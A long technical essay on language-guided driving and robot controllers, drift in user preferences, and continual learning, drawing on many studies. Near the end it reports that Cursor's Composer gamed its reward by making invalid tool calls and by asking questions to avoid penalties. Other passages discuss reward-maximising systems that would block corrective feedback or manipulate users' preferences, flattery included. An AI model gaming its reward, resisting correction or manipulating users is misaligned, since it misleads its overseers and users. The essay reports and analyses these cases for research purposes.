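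Standard tests can hide this weakness. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without any instructions, and it still succeeded 44.6 percent of the time across 24 simulated tasks. A policy that received instructions succeeded 47.8 percent of the time. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image alone was often enough to identify the task. The second policy may have followed its instructions, but its score is poor evidence that it did.

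A policy can also learn the wrong meaning for a word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 paper, rearranged coloured objects so that their positions no longer matched those in training. It reports that one model, GR00T-N1.6, chose correctly every time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5 percent of the time when it gave a colour, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model had linked the word "red" to a downward movement. In a car, "take the main road" could come to mean "turn left" if the main road was on the left in most of the recordings.

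Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found similar shortcuts across six models. Some arms carried on with the scene's original task despite a new instruction. Others reached for where the requested object had been in training, although it had since moved. In π0.5, the network's attention followed the object to its new position while the arm still went to the old one, so a display of that attention would have been misleading.

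Rewording an instruction can solve the simpler problem of a controller misunderstanding it. In *RoboThink* (2026), paraphrased instructions cut one policy's success to 51 percent. A language model fixed the misunderstanding by rewriting indirect requests as plain commands, without retraining the policy. In a car, such a model could turn "I'm not enjoying this" into "drive at 30 km/h", preferably after checking that the rider was complaining about the speed.

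A good test has to check that a robot's decision stays the same when only the wording of an instruction changes, and that it changes when the meaning does. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) checks both. "Slow down before the bridge" and "reduce speed before the bridge" should produce the same braking, while "slow down after the bridge" should make the robot brake later.

### Switching in the middle of a manoeuvre

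One remedy is to exaggerate the effect of the new instruction. The method in *DeRail* runs the policy several times on the same image, once with the new instruction and once for each task that might be interfering. It then pushes the action away from those tasks. With one interfering task, the correction is

corrected action = new action + w × (new action − interfering action)

where w sets the strength. Suppose a rider changes "turn left" to "go straight on" as the car enters a junction. With the old instruction, the policy steers 10 degrees to the left. With the new one, it still steers 6 degrees to the left. If w is 1.5, the corrected angle is 6 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 0, and the car goes straight.

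The method raised π0.5's success rate on the second set of tasks from 5.8 to 54.6 percent for switches between steps 15 and 21, but the rate reached only 14.2 percent for the latest switches. The method also extrapolates beyond anything the policy chose, so it could produce more steering than an icy road allows, and a car would have to apply its grip limit to the result.

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the robot's position. A policy may complete a task reliably from its usual starting position but be unable to begin it from where the previous task left the arm. Changing the instruction just before the gripper touched an object had 10 to 100 times less effect on the chosen movement than changing it at the start of the approach. The paper's method adjusts the network's internal values so that the arm first returns to a position from which the new task worked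 in training. Across three models, this raised success rates from 3–26 percent to 47–65 percent.

*RoboThink* has the robot undo the movements it has made before it starts the corrected task. After three chunks of the wrong task, one policy completed the corrected task in 7 percent of runs without this step and 91 percent with it. The earlier *SwitchVLA* (2025) trained a policy to account for how far the current task had progressed when a new instruction arrived.

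A car can rarely undo its movements. It cannot reverse out of a junction into traffic or regain the distance it used while braking. If a rider cancels a left turn halfway through, the safest response is usually to finish the turn and plan a new route from there. The controller should therefore set a cutoff point for accepting each change. That point comes earlier on ice, where changing speed or direction takes more distance.

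### When the policy lacks the skill

An instruction cannot produce a behaviour the policy has never learned, however it is worded. An owner can ask the car to steer into a slide like a rally driver, but a policy trained only on ordinary driving has not learned that manoeuvre. *Causeway* has the same limit, since it restores access to a task the policy has already learned and cannot teach a new one.

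Li and colleagues found a similar limit with another steering method. They kept the robot's policy fixed and trained a small network to choose the random values that the policy turns into actions. In the hardest conveyor case, success rose from none of 5 trials to 9 of 15, but results in some other conditions got worse. The network could only select behaviour the policy could already produce. Changing how many actions the robot committed to brought a similar overall gain with no training.

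Developers can find out why an instruction failed by making a few comparisons. If a plain command works where a paraphrase fails, the wording caused the failure. If the command works from a standard starting position but not in the middle of another task, the cause is the situation in which it was given. If it fails from every position and in every wording, the policy probably needs new training data.

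### Combining words with a hand on the wheel

A steering correction takes effect quickly, but its purpose is often unclear. An owner who steers left past a snowbank may want more distance from the snow or may prefer the left side of the lane. Saying "keep away from the snowbank" makes the reason clear but doesn't specify how much distance is enough.

QuickLAP uses both signals. The car scores each possible path by adding up features such as its distance from obstacles, its position in the lane and its speed, each multiplied by a weight. One language model identifies which features the user is talking about. A second suggests how much each weight should change and how confident it is. For each feature, the update is

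new weight = old weight + (σ²Δ + L) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the steering correction changed the feature, and L is the weight change the language model suggests. The uncertainty σ² is small when the words are clear. Λ measures resistance to change, and is low for features the user mentioned and high for the others.

Suppose the correction increases the distance from the snowbank by 0.5 and worsens the lane position by 0.5, on the scales the car uses. If the car learns from steering alone, with Λ = 1, the snowbank weight rises by 0.5 and the lane weight falls by 0.5. The car would then stay further from snow but also keep to its lane less closely for the rest of the drive. If the owner also makes the clear request, with L = 2 and σ² = 0.1 for the snowbank, the snowbank weight rises by 1.86. The lane position, which the owner did not mention, has Λ = 100, L = 0 and σ² = 10, so its weight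 falls by only 0.005. If the owner had just said "careful", the snowbank might have L = 0.5 and σ² = 10, and its weight would rise by 0.5, the same as with steering alone.

In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error between the learned weights and the user's true ones. On a two-lane road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.594 with steering corrections alone and 0.076 with QuickLAP, or 87 percent lower. The improvement was much smaller with real people. Fifteen non-experts corrected the simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, and the errors were 0.58 with steering alone, 0.57 with language alone and 0.46 with both.

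The simulated users had described the relevant feature, as in "avoid the obstacle", but people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features. The participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than steering corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. Combining words with steering helped with mistakes. When one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, QuickLAP limited the effect of the mistake. It also resolved another participant's "coin" to "cone", because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

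### Asking for speed on ice

A clear instruction can still be dangerous. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated car that accepts requests for faster or gentler driving on slippery roads. A language model turns each request into settings, such as the allowed distance from the lane centre and the initial estimate of road friction. A separate controller then chooses the steering and braking, and checks every action against a safety condition.

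The controller estimates the probability P that the car will stay within the permitted distance of the lane centre for a set time ahead. If the required probability is 0.9, each action must satisfy

expected change in P per second ≥ −a(P − 0.9)

where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and P = 0.95, the action may lower P by at most 0.025 per second. If P has dropped to 0.88, the action must raise it by at least 0.01 per second. Wang and colleagues prove that the average probability then stays at or above 0.9, provided it starts above that level and an action that meets the condition always exists.

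The system received an aggressive request on one run and a cautious one on the next, with a friction coefficient μ between 0.3 and 0.4. The arrows in the table show the change from the first run to the second.

| Language model | Mean speed (km/h) | Mean distance from lane centre (m) | Time within 3 m of lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 → 28 | 0.78 → 0.55 | 99% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 → 25 | 0.90 → 0.39 | 99% → 96% |
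| DeepSeek-Chat | 31 → 26 | 0.87 → 0.43 | 100% → 100% |

The car responded to the requests in every case, but the safety measure is lenient, because a lane is typically about 3.5 m wide and a car whose centre is 3 m from the middle of its lane is in the next lane or off the road. In a wider comparison of controllers, only 37 of 108 combinations of settings were feasible, meaning that at least one controller achieved a safety probability of 0.3.

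Wang and colleagues also tested a case in which a user wrongly insisted that the icy road was dry. The language models set the initial friction estimate between 0.82 and 0.90, and measurements during the run brought it down to about 0.35. The car spent 94 to 100 percent of the time within 3 m of the lane centre. On the second run, two of the three models started from a lower estimate despite the user's claim, but DeepSeek-Chat still began at 0.84.

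The correction takes longer when the controller gives the claim more weight. Suppose its friction estimate starts at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value is 0.35, and each reading has noise of 0.3. The estimate then takes 36 readings to move halfway to the true value. At five readings a second, a car going 50 km/h travels 100 m in that time. With an initial standard deviation of 0.3, one reading is enough. The simulation also supplies direct readings of friction, which a gently driven car would not have. A controller should therefore slow down at once if a rider reports ice, but treat a claim that the road is dry as weak evidence.

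### Limits no rider can override

The safety condition enforces only the limit it is given. One sample request from Wang and colleagues is for the car to allow wider lane deviations for faster manoeuvres. If the language model loosens the limit in response, the car can drive closer to the edge of the road and still satisfy the condition. Riders should be able to tighten such limits but not loosen them beyond a fixed maximum.

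The car can drive at the lowest of the requested speed, the legal limit, the limit set by its operating conditions and the speed from which it can stop within the clear road ahead. In the earlier example of wet ice with 60 m of clear road, the safe speed was 36 km/h. If a rider asks for 70 km/h there, the car drives at 36 km/h and tells the rider why, but it follows a request for 25 km/h.

A request to slow down or stop is not always safe to follow, because a slow or stopped car can endanger the traffic behind it. The car may have to offer a quieter route or a safer place to stop instead. If two passengers disagree, the car can follow the more cautious request until the owner decides, as long as that request is also safe for other traffic.

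### When an instruction should expire

An instruction that suits one street can cause problems on the next. Suppose the owner asks for 30 km/h on an icy street, and the car stays at that speed for another 18 km of dry road where it could do 50. The journey takes over 14 minutes longer than necessary. Still following an old request for brisk driving when the car reaches ice does more harm than this delay.

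QuickLAP assumes that a user's preferences stay the same within an episode, and its update has no term that makes a correction fade. In Wang and colleagues' system, a request shapes the next run, and the language model also receives the history of earlier runs. In one of their examples, the user's third message had nothing to do with driving, so the model inferred what the user wanted from previous runs. Using the history saves the user from repeating every request, but it also means an old request can stay in effect without anyone deciding that it should.

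The simplest solution is to decide when each instruction will expire at the time the car accepts it. "Pull ahead" expires when the car stops again, and "slow down on the bridge" expires at the far side. "Drive gently until the ice is gone" is harder to end correctly, because driving gently gives the car little evidence about grip. The car could use road temperature and reports from other cars, or ask the rider once it reaches a gritted main road. If an instruction includes no place, time or condition, a sensible default is for it to expire at the end of the trip.

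When a request for slower driving expires, the car should announce this and speed up gradually, because the rider may have a reason for going slowly that the car's sensors cannot detect. When a request for faster driving expires, the car can return to its normal speed without asking. An instruction such as "Never take the hill road in winter" applies beyond a single trip, so the car has to store it as a lasting preference.

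## Keeping learned preferences up to date

The car's record of its owner's preferences includes requests, such as avoiding the hill road every winter, but the owner never put most of it into words. Such records go out of date. Suppose the car frightens its owner by how it takes a bend in January. The owner may want the same balance of speed and safety as in July, but the car's way of achieving it no longer works on ice. This is called a stale policy, and a better response to the road fixes it. Or the owner may want a different balance, for example after having a child, while the car still follows the old one. This is called a stale preference, an outdated estimate of what the user wants, and only new information about the owner can fix it.

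### Storing the trade-off instead of the habit

Suppose that in July the owner was happy for the car to take a bend with a 50 m radius at 50 km/h. If the car stored this preference as "corners fast", or as a speed of 50 km/h for that bend, it would slide wide when it applied the preference on ice. If the owner braked for the icy bend, the car could wrongly infer that the owner now preferred to corner more slowly in general.

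The car could instead store the share of the available grip that the owner likes to use. In July the owner used 3.9 of the 8.8 m/s² available in the bend, or 44 percent. If that share stays the same, the preferred speed is proportional to the square root of the friction coefficient μ. The table gives the speed in the bend for the July owner and for a new parent who wants to use half as much grip.

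| Stored preference | Dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) | Packed snow (μ = 0.2) | Wet ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 km/h in this bend" | 50 km/h | Slides wide | Slides wide |
| 44 percent of the grip | 50 km/h | 24 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 22 percent of the grip | 35 km/h | 17 km/h | 12 km/h |

An owner who drives the bend at 17 km/h in January may have the same preferences as in July and be driving on wet ice, or may have become more cautious after having a child and be driving on packed snow. To distinguish these cases, the car needs a friction estimate or data from the same bend when it is dry. If the owner also slows to 35 km/h on dry asphalt, the preference has probably changed.

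Describing an owner's preference as a share of grip is still a simplification. Some owners want a larger margin on ice because there is a ditch beside the road, or because nobody knows exactly how slippery it is. July data would also fit a limit on speed, on the sideways force passengers feel, or on the share of grip, so they aren't enough to tell which one the owner cares about. Drives on wet autumn roads would help distinguish them.

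Research on human goals gives some support for storing the trade-off. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people often kept a goal and changed the means when circumstances changed. It also describes wants that last only hours, because hunger, arousal and scarcity affect how people weigh risk and delay. One rushed drive to work is therefore weak evidence of what the owner will want next week.

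### Learning from choices and behaviour

Most people can say which of two drives they preferred, but few could give a number for how much safety they would trade to save a minute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers use such comparisons to train a reward model that predicts people's choices, then train the policy to score well on that model without moving too far from its starting behaviour. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the approach to train systems for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between short clips.

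The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward for each option. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance. A difference of 1 raises the better option's chance to 73 percent, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts r until the recorded choices are as likely as possible.

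Corrections like those in QuickLAP are another source of evidence about preferences. Ordinary behaviour provides far more data, but its meaning is less clear. For example, a passenger who doesn't object when the car takes a bend fast may like the speed or may not have noticed it.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PersonaMem-v3* when they built simulated users from more than a million anonymised social-media events. Only about 5 percent of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. Most of the rest were posts that people scrolled past, perhaps because they disliked them or were busy. The researchers gave each supporting explicit event one point and each implicit one half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit events or 50 from implicit ones, which meant 100 implicit events. A short-lived intent, such as an interest in one trip, needed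 only 3 points.

High thresholds prevent a system from inferring too much from one event. They also slow it down when someone's preference really has changed, because the system has to collect evidence for the new preference when it already has plenty for the old one.

### How old choices outvote new ones

Suppose the owner makes 50 comparisons a month. For ten months they always choose the brisk drive, and for the two months since their child was born they always choose the gentle one. The car now has 500 comparisons favoring brisk and 100 favoring gentle. A Bradley-Terry model that ignores dates predicts that the owner will choose the brisk drive 83 percent of the time, and it treats the choices from the last two months as noise.

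Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, gave older comparisons less weight. They adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

γ^(age)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 a month in the car example, the brisk choices have a total weight of 25 and the gentle ones 75, so the prediction for brisk falls to 25 percent. With γ = 0.8 the old choices still win, at 61 percent.

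Faster discounting makes the estimate noisier, as faster forgetting does for friction. With γ = 0.5, the 600 comparisons carry only about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones. If the owner's preferences had not changed, this discounting would double the estimate's random error for no benefit.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using simulated preference changes. In some tests, they labelled the older comparisons with one automatic judge and the newer ones with another. When the switch was recent and affected most comparisons, the discounted method was up to 20 percent more accurate at predicting current preferences than methods that ignored dates. When preferences changed gradually, the gap was around 10 percent. When they did not change, the method did as well as ordinary training. Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

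The experiments are good evidence that ignoring dates does harm, but weaker evidence about real people. Other tests shifted gradually from US survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, but a country's average opinion is a poor substitute for one person changing their mind. In one group of tests, the researchers also calculated the discount from the date of the change, which would not be available to a car.

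Discounting by age is also wrong for preferences that return. With γ = 0.5 a month, a choice the owner made last January has lost 99.95 percent of its weight by December, just before it matters again. And if the owner chose gentle drives in January only because of the ice, discounting the earlier July choices would teach the car that the owner had become cautious, and it would drive too slowly through dry bends in April. The comparisons have to include the road conditions before the car discounts any of them.

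*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a newer approach, a reward model that adapts to unfamiliar preferences from examples in its input, without retraining. The model also uses the time a person takes to choose, because a quick answer suggests a strong preference. The paper argues mathematically that response times supply information that choices alone can lack. In a car, though, a driver may answer slowly only because they are watching traffic.

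### When an assistant's memory is out of date

Software assistants often store preferences as text, and several benchmarks test whether an assistant detects when a stored preference no longer holds. In the simplest cases, the user states the change. *AlpsBench* (2026) requires an assistant to keep, add or modify memories after a new conversation and compares the result with human annotations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks whether an answer follows a newer preference instead of an older one, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) includes information that users correct or withdraw.

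People often don't say when their preferences or habits have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer it. Similarly, a car's owner might ask for the quickest way home from the maternity ward without mentioning cornering. The request is still a good reason to question a record that the owner likes brisk cornering.

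Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and hid each one in a long history of unrelated conversations. They asked the assistant directly whether the old fact still held. They also asked misleading questions that assumed it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. Finally, they made ordinary requests, such as for a commute plan, that the assistant could answer well only by taking the new situation into account. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two types of conflict.

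| System | Direct question | Misleading question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem, a memory add-on | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, the researchers' prototype | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are probably out of date, but the pattern is still informative. When asked directly, Gemini usually answered correctly that the old fact had expired, but it answered most of the misleading questions as if the fact were still true. Owners often make requests that can mislead in the same way, such as "Take the bends the way I like them," which assumes that the record is right.

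Failed searches explain only part of this. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of the direct and misleading questions, but even when it did, it answered 99 percent of the misleading ones wrongly. The problem began when it stored the new information. The old memory was among the three entries it retrieved in 60.5 percent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those old memories as needing an update.

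CUPMem makes that decision as soon as new information arrives. It searches for older memories that the information might affect, including those on other subjects, and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. With the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. However, CUPMem was much worse than Gemini at handling ordinary requests, which a car would mostly receive.

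### Recording where a preference applies

A controller can make the same kind of mistake by using an outdated record or by using a record in the wrong situation. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores four things about each preference: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. A car's entry might read "likes brisk cornering; 14 drives, June to August; dry roads, alone in the car; active". This entry does not apply when the owner drives with a baby on board, but the car does not need to delete it.

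In a test of personalised questions, the method answered 53.7 percent correctly with one language model and 48.4 percent with another, in each case almost five points more than the best rival memory system. Giving the first model the user's entire history worked better, at 56.9 percent.

The evidence, scope and status fields contributed only a small part of the gain. A version trained to write plain notes without them scored 1.3 and 1.9 points lower. In a separate test of tasks such as ordering deliveries, one of the two models completed 17.3 percent of tasks in all four attempts with the plain notes, against 13.1 percent with the full records. Training the system to select what mattered for the current request helped far more than adding these fields. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still handles withdrawn preferences imperfectly.

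Another test also found preferences being applied too widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied preferences about the assistant's own conduct, such as whether it should confirm an action before carrying it out. Their four simulated users had separate preferences for work and private life, and five of each user's 28 preferences changed over four months. Memory systems that searched past conversations chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it carried preferences over between work and private life. Even when the correct preference was available, the language models tended to keep to their default behaviour.

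### When to ask again

The car can avoid much of this guesswork if it can ask the owner. The owner will not want to confirm every preference before every trip, so the car needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

Take a preference with two values, brisk or gentle, that flips with probability p each month. A record n months old is right if the preference has flipped an even number of times since then:

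P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

With p = 5 percent, the record is right with probability 0.95 after one month, 0.905 after two, 0.86 after three and 0.64 after a year. The probability approaches 0.5 but never falls below it, so a very old record is about as good as a coin toss.

Asking is worthwhile when acting on the record would be worse on average than asking. If acting wrongly is ten times as bad as asking a question, the car should ask once the chance of error passes 10 percent. That chance is 9.5 percent after two months and 13.6 percent after three, so the car asks again from the third month. The table gives the first month when asking is worthwhile for other values.

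| Cost of a wrong action, in questions | Flips 1% a month | Flips 5% a month | Flips 15% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Month 55 | Month 11 | Month 4 |
| 10 | Month 12 | Month 3 | Month 1 |
| 50 | Month 3 | Month 1 | Month 1 |

This rule considers only the next decision, although the answer will also help with later ones. Suppose the car makes one such decision a month, with the original values of 5 percent and ten questions. If it follows the rule and asks every third month, the combined burden of questions and mistakes averages the equivalent of 0.82 questions a month. Asking every second month reduces that to 0.75. The difference is larger when mistakes are less serious. If a wrong action is only as bad as two questions, a car following the rule never asks, and the average burden rises towards one question a month. Asking every five months would cut it to 0.38.

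The flip rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because Li and colleagues chose the rate of about 4.5 percent a month when they designed their test. Real preferences also don't change at a steady rate, and may stay the same for years and then change in a single week, such as when a child is born.

The car should therefore ask sooner when something suggests a change. Suppose the record is two months old and the owner brakes before a dry bend that the car was about to take fast. If such braking is four times as likely when the preference has changed as when it hasn't, the chance that the record is wrong rises from 9.5 to 30 percent, and the car should ask before the next trip. Until it has an answer it can drive gently, since taking a bend too slowly is usually better than frightening the owner.

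Questions also become more tiring with repetition. Li and colleagues point out that an assistant can complete every task and still wear its user out with confirmations. The car therefore also has to learn how often its user wants to be asked, and this preference may change after a single bad experience. The car can reduce the burden by asking only while parked, and by asking about the trade-off once instead of about every bend.

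### The case for continuing feedback

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a more general argument for continuing to learn what people want, using the analogy of a car with no sensors. To program it to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, someone would have to predict the weather, every other vehicle and the friction along the whole route. This could work in principle, but not in practice, because small errors build up over the journey. It is far easier to build a car that measures where it is and corrects its course.

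Shah argues that a system given a fixed description of human wishes is like the car without sensors. The description would have to be right for every future situation, including ones nobody has imagined. New circumstances and technologies change what people value, much as gusts of wind push a car off its line. Any workable design therefore needs some way to take in new information about what people want, though it need not ask them every few seconds or have a separate part for doing so.

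He also says the comparison breaks down because people often do not know what they want, whereas the driver to Los Angeles knows the destination. Their feedback can be mistaken, so designers also have to look after how people work out what they want and protect that process from manipulation. People may also face questions too complex for them to judge. Shah is fairly optimistic about this, because the simpler questions would probably be settled by then and AI tools could help with the rest.

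A further difficulty arises with the design he considers most obvious, in which a system keeps updating its estimate of the reward but always acts to maximise the current estimate. Judged by the current estimate, any future change to it would lead to worse actions, so the system would have a reason to block the feedback. Changes in a system's own goals are a separate problem from changes in its owner's, but here a system that resists the former can fail to track the latter.

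### When the car changes what its owner wants

The argument so far assumes that the car only observes the owner's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the case in which the system also changes them. In their model, each action can alter both the outside world and the person's state of mind, which determines how the person scores the next action.

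Suppose the owner scores each week's driving out of 10. At first, brisk driving gets 7 and gentle driving gets 4. After five weeks of gentle driving, the owner has got used to it and gives it 9, while brisk driving would now get only 5. Over eight weeks, brisk driving totals 56 points and gentle driving 47. Gentle driving has the higher total from the 13th week onwards, and over 26 weeks it leads by 209 to 182. A car that maximises its score over six months would therefore drive gently against the owner's wishes until those wishes changed.

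A car can learn to manipulate people without being designed to. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run. Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but leaves others. A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets the next click, even though it damages the user's trust. A system with a longer horizon would take that damage into account.

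Whether the change is bad depends on facts that the scores don't include. An owner who comes to enjoy gentle driving in winter may be safer and happier. But if "brisk" and "gentle" were swapped, the same scores would apply to a car that gets a careful driver hooked on speed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right behaviour in such a case, and that someone has to judge which influence is acceptable.

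### Which self should count

They compare eight answers to the question of whose scores a system should maximise. The table applies each answer to the 26 weeks of driving, assuming that brisk driving would have continued without any influence.

| Whose preferences count | What the car does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Drives gently until the owner likes it | Rewards making people easier to please |
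| The person at the end | The same, and it pays even sooner | Ignores every objection along the way |
| The person at the start | Stays brisk | Holds people to wishes they may outgrow |
| The person they would have become without the system | Stays brisk | Gives up on helping people to change for the better |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Stays brisk | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
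| The person now, looking one step ahead | Stays brisk | Less capable, and still open to clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, each at least as well off as without the system | Stays brisk | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences gains nothing from making that person easier to please, but it can still push people away from what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike living as one. A system that optimized for his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

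Language model training similarly relies on the preferences people have at the end of an interaction, because people rate answers after reading them. Training can therefore favour answers that win the reader over. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such models flatter their users.

The examples are small and invented. They show that each answer can fail or become too cautious to be useful, but not how often this would happen with real users. The analysis assumes that the system already knows how people's preferences change. This makes the conclusion stronger, because the disagreement remains even with perfect knowledge. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people who haven't settled the theory still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

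Kanwal and Tran would judge how a preference changes instead of choosing one version of the person. They want changes to be coherent, free of manipulation, based on accurate beliefs and acceptable to the person on reflection. This approach fits the driving example better than any row of the table, since an owner who knew about the plan could agree to try gentle driving for a month. But designers would have to measure reflection and manipulation, which is much harder than counting complaints.

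Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because the wording of the question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the matching death rate. Similarly, "Shall I drive the way you usually like?" and "Shall I take more risk to save a minute?" could refer to the same bend and get different replies. A fairer question would state both the time saved and the extra risk, and the maker should not choose whichever wording gets the most agreement.

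The hardest case for a car is an owner who disagrees with their own earlier decision. Suppose that in October the owner tells the car to refuse any request for faster driving on ice, and in January, late for work, asks for exactly that. If the car obeys, the October instruction was pointless, but if it refuses, it overrules what the owner wants now. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people plan to be patient and then reverse the plan as the moment approaches, which is a reason to give the October decision some weight. The car could accept a change to such a rule only while parked and apply it from the following day. The rule would then still protect an owner who is merely late, though a real change of mind would not take effect until the next day.

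## Deciding whether a controller may keep learning in service

A car that learns its owner's preferences changes a few stored numbers. If it also keeps training its driving policy, it changes the network that steers and brakes, and after a few months that network may differ from the one its maker tested. The maker has to decide before release how much of this learning to allow.

| Arrangement | What changes after release | What the maker tests | Main weakness |
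|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Estimates such as μ, but no weights | The exact network in every car | Slowly goes out of date |
| Scheduled retraining | Weights, perhaps twice a year | Each new version before release | Out of date between releases |
| Learning in service | Weights, while the car is in use | The first version and the learning method | Cars may run networks nobody has tested |

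More frequent retraining provides much of the benefit of learning in service. Suppose a frozen controller loses one point a month on a 100-point driving test, and each retraining restores it fully. With one release a year, it averages 6 points below its best. With monthly releases, it averages 0.5 points below, so continuous learning could add at most another half point. The gain would be larger if conditions often changed within a month in ways that fast adaptation could not handle.

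### The case for never stopping

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual learning problems as those in which "the best agents never stop learning". Go is a different kind of problem, because a program that has mastered it can stop learning. The paper treats every learning system as a search through a set of policies, in which a learning rule picks a policy from the set after each new experience. The search ends if the system settles on one policy and follows it forever. A problem calls for continual learning if all the best-performing systems keep searching.

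Whether a car counts as a continual learner depends on which policies are in the set. Take a car with frozen weights that adjusts its braking to its latest friction estimate. If the set contains a separate braking policy for each value of the friction coefficient μ, the car keeps switching between policies and never stops learning. If the set contains policies that include the friction estimator, the car has settled on one of them. A car can therefore meet the definition without its network's weights changing on the road.

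Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to released systems. They argue that learning should continue when no optimal policy is within practical reach and the system still receives a reward. A checkers program that has provably solved the game doesn't meet the first condition. For other systems, they suggest asking whether performance falls without intervention and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If so, freezing the policy wastes feedback that could improve it.

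This argument applies only when developers can trust the rewards. A factory has plenty of instruments to score a robot vacuum cleaner's work, but feedback in a home is sporadic. A worn sensor can also report misleading results and corrupt whatever the system learns from them.

### The rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum whose hinge rusts. The controller applies torque to swing a rod upright and hold it there, while the damping at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time. One controller kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

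The later copies did as well as the learner when the hinge was clean. As the hinge rusted and stiffened, the copies got worse because they had not learned the larger torques it required, while the learner stayed close to its best. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

The pendulum is more like a car whose parts wear slowly than one that suddenly meets ice. Its controller also receives an accurate reward at every step, and a rod that falls can swing up again. The frozen copies had no estimate of the damping, so the experiment doesn't compare continual learning with fast adaptation. In the earlier Half-Cheetah test, an adaptive layer recovered much of a frozen policy's performance after the damping changed. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

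### Learning from programmers

Cursor Tab, one of their two commercial examples, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

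0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would accept only about 1 percent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. Cursor compared the new model with the previous one rather than with a frozen copy trained on the same data, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from frequent updates.

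*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers had discarded examples in which it made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Because those examples never lowered its reward, it learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the effect on the editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward.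 Similarly, if a car's reward ignored everything that happened after a handover, the car could learn to hand control to its owner just before each difficult junction.

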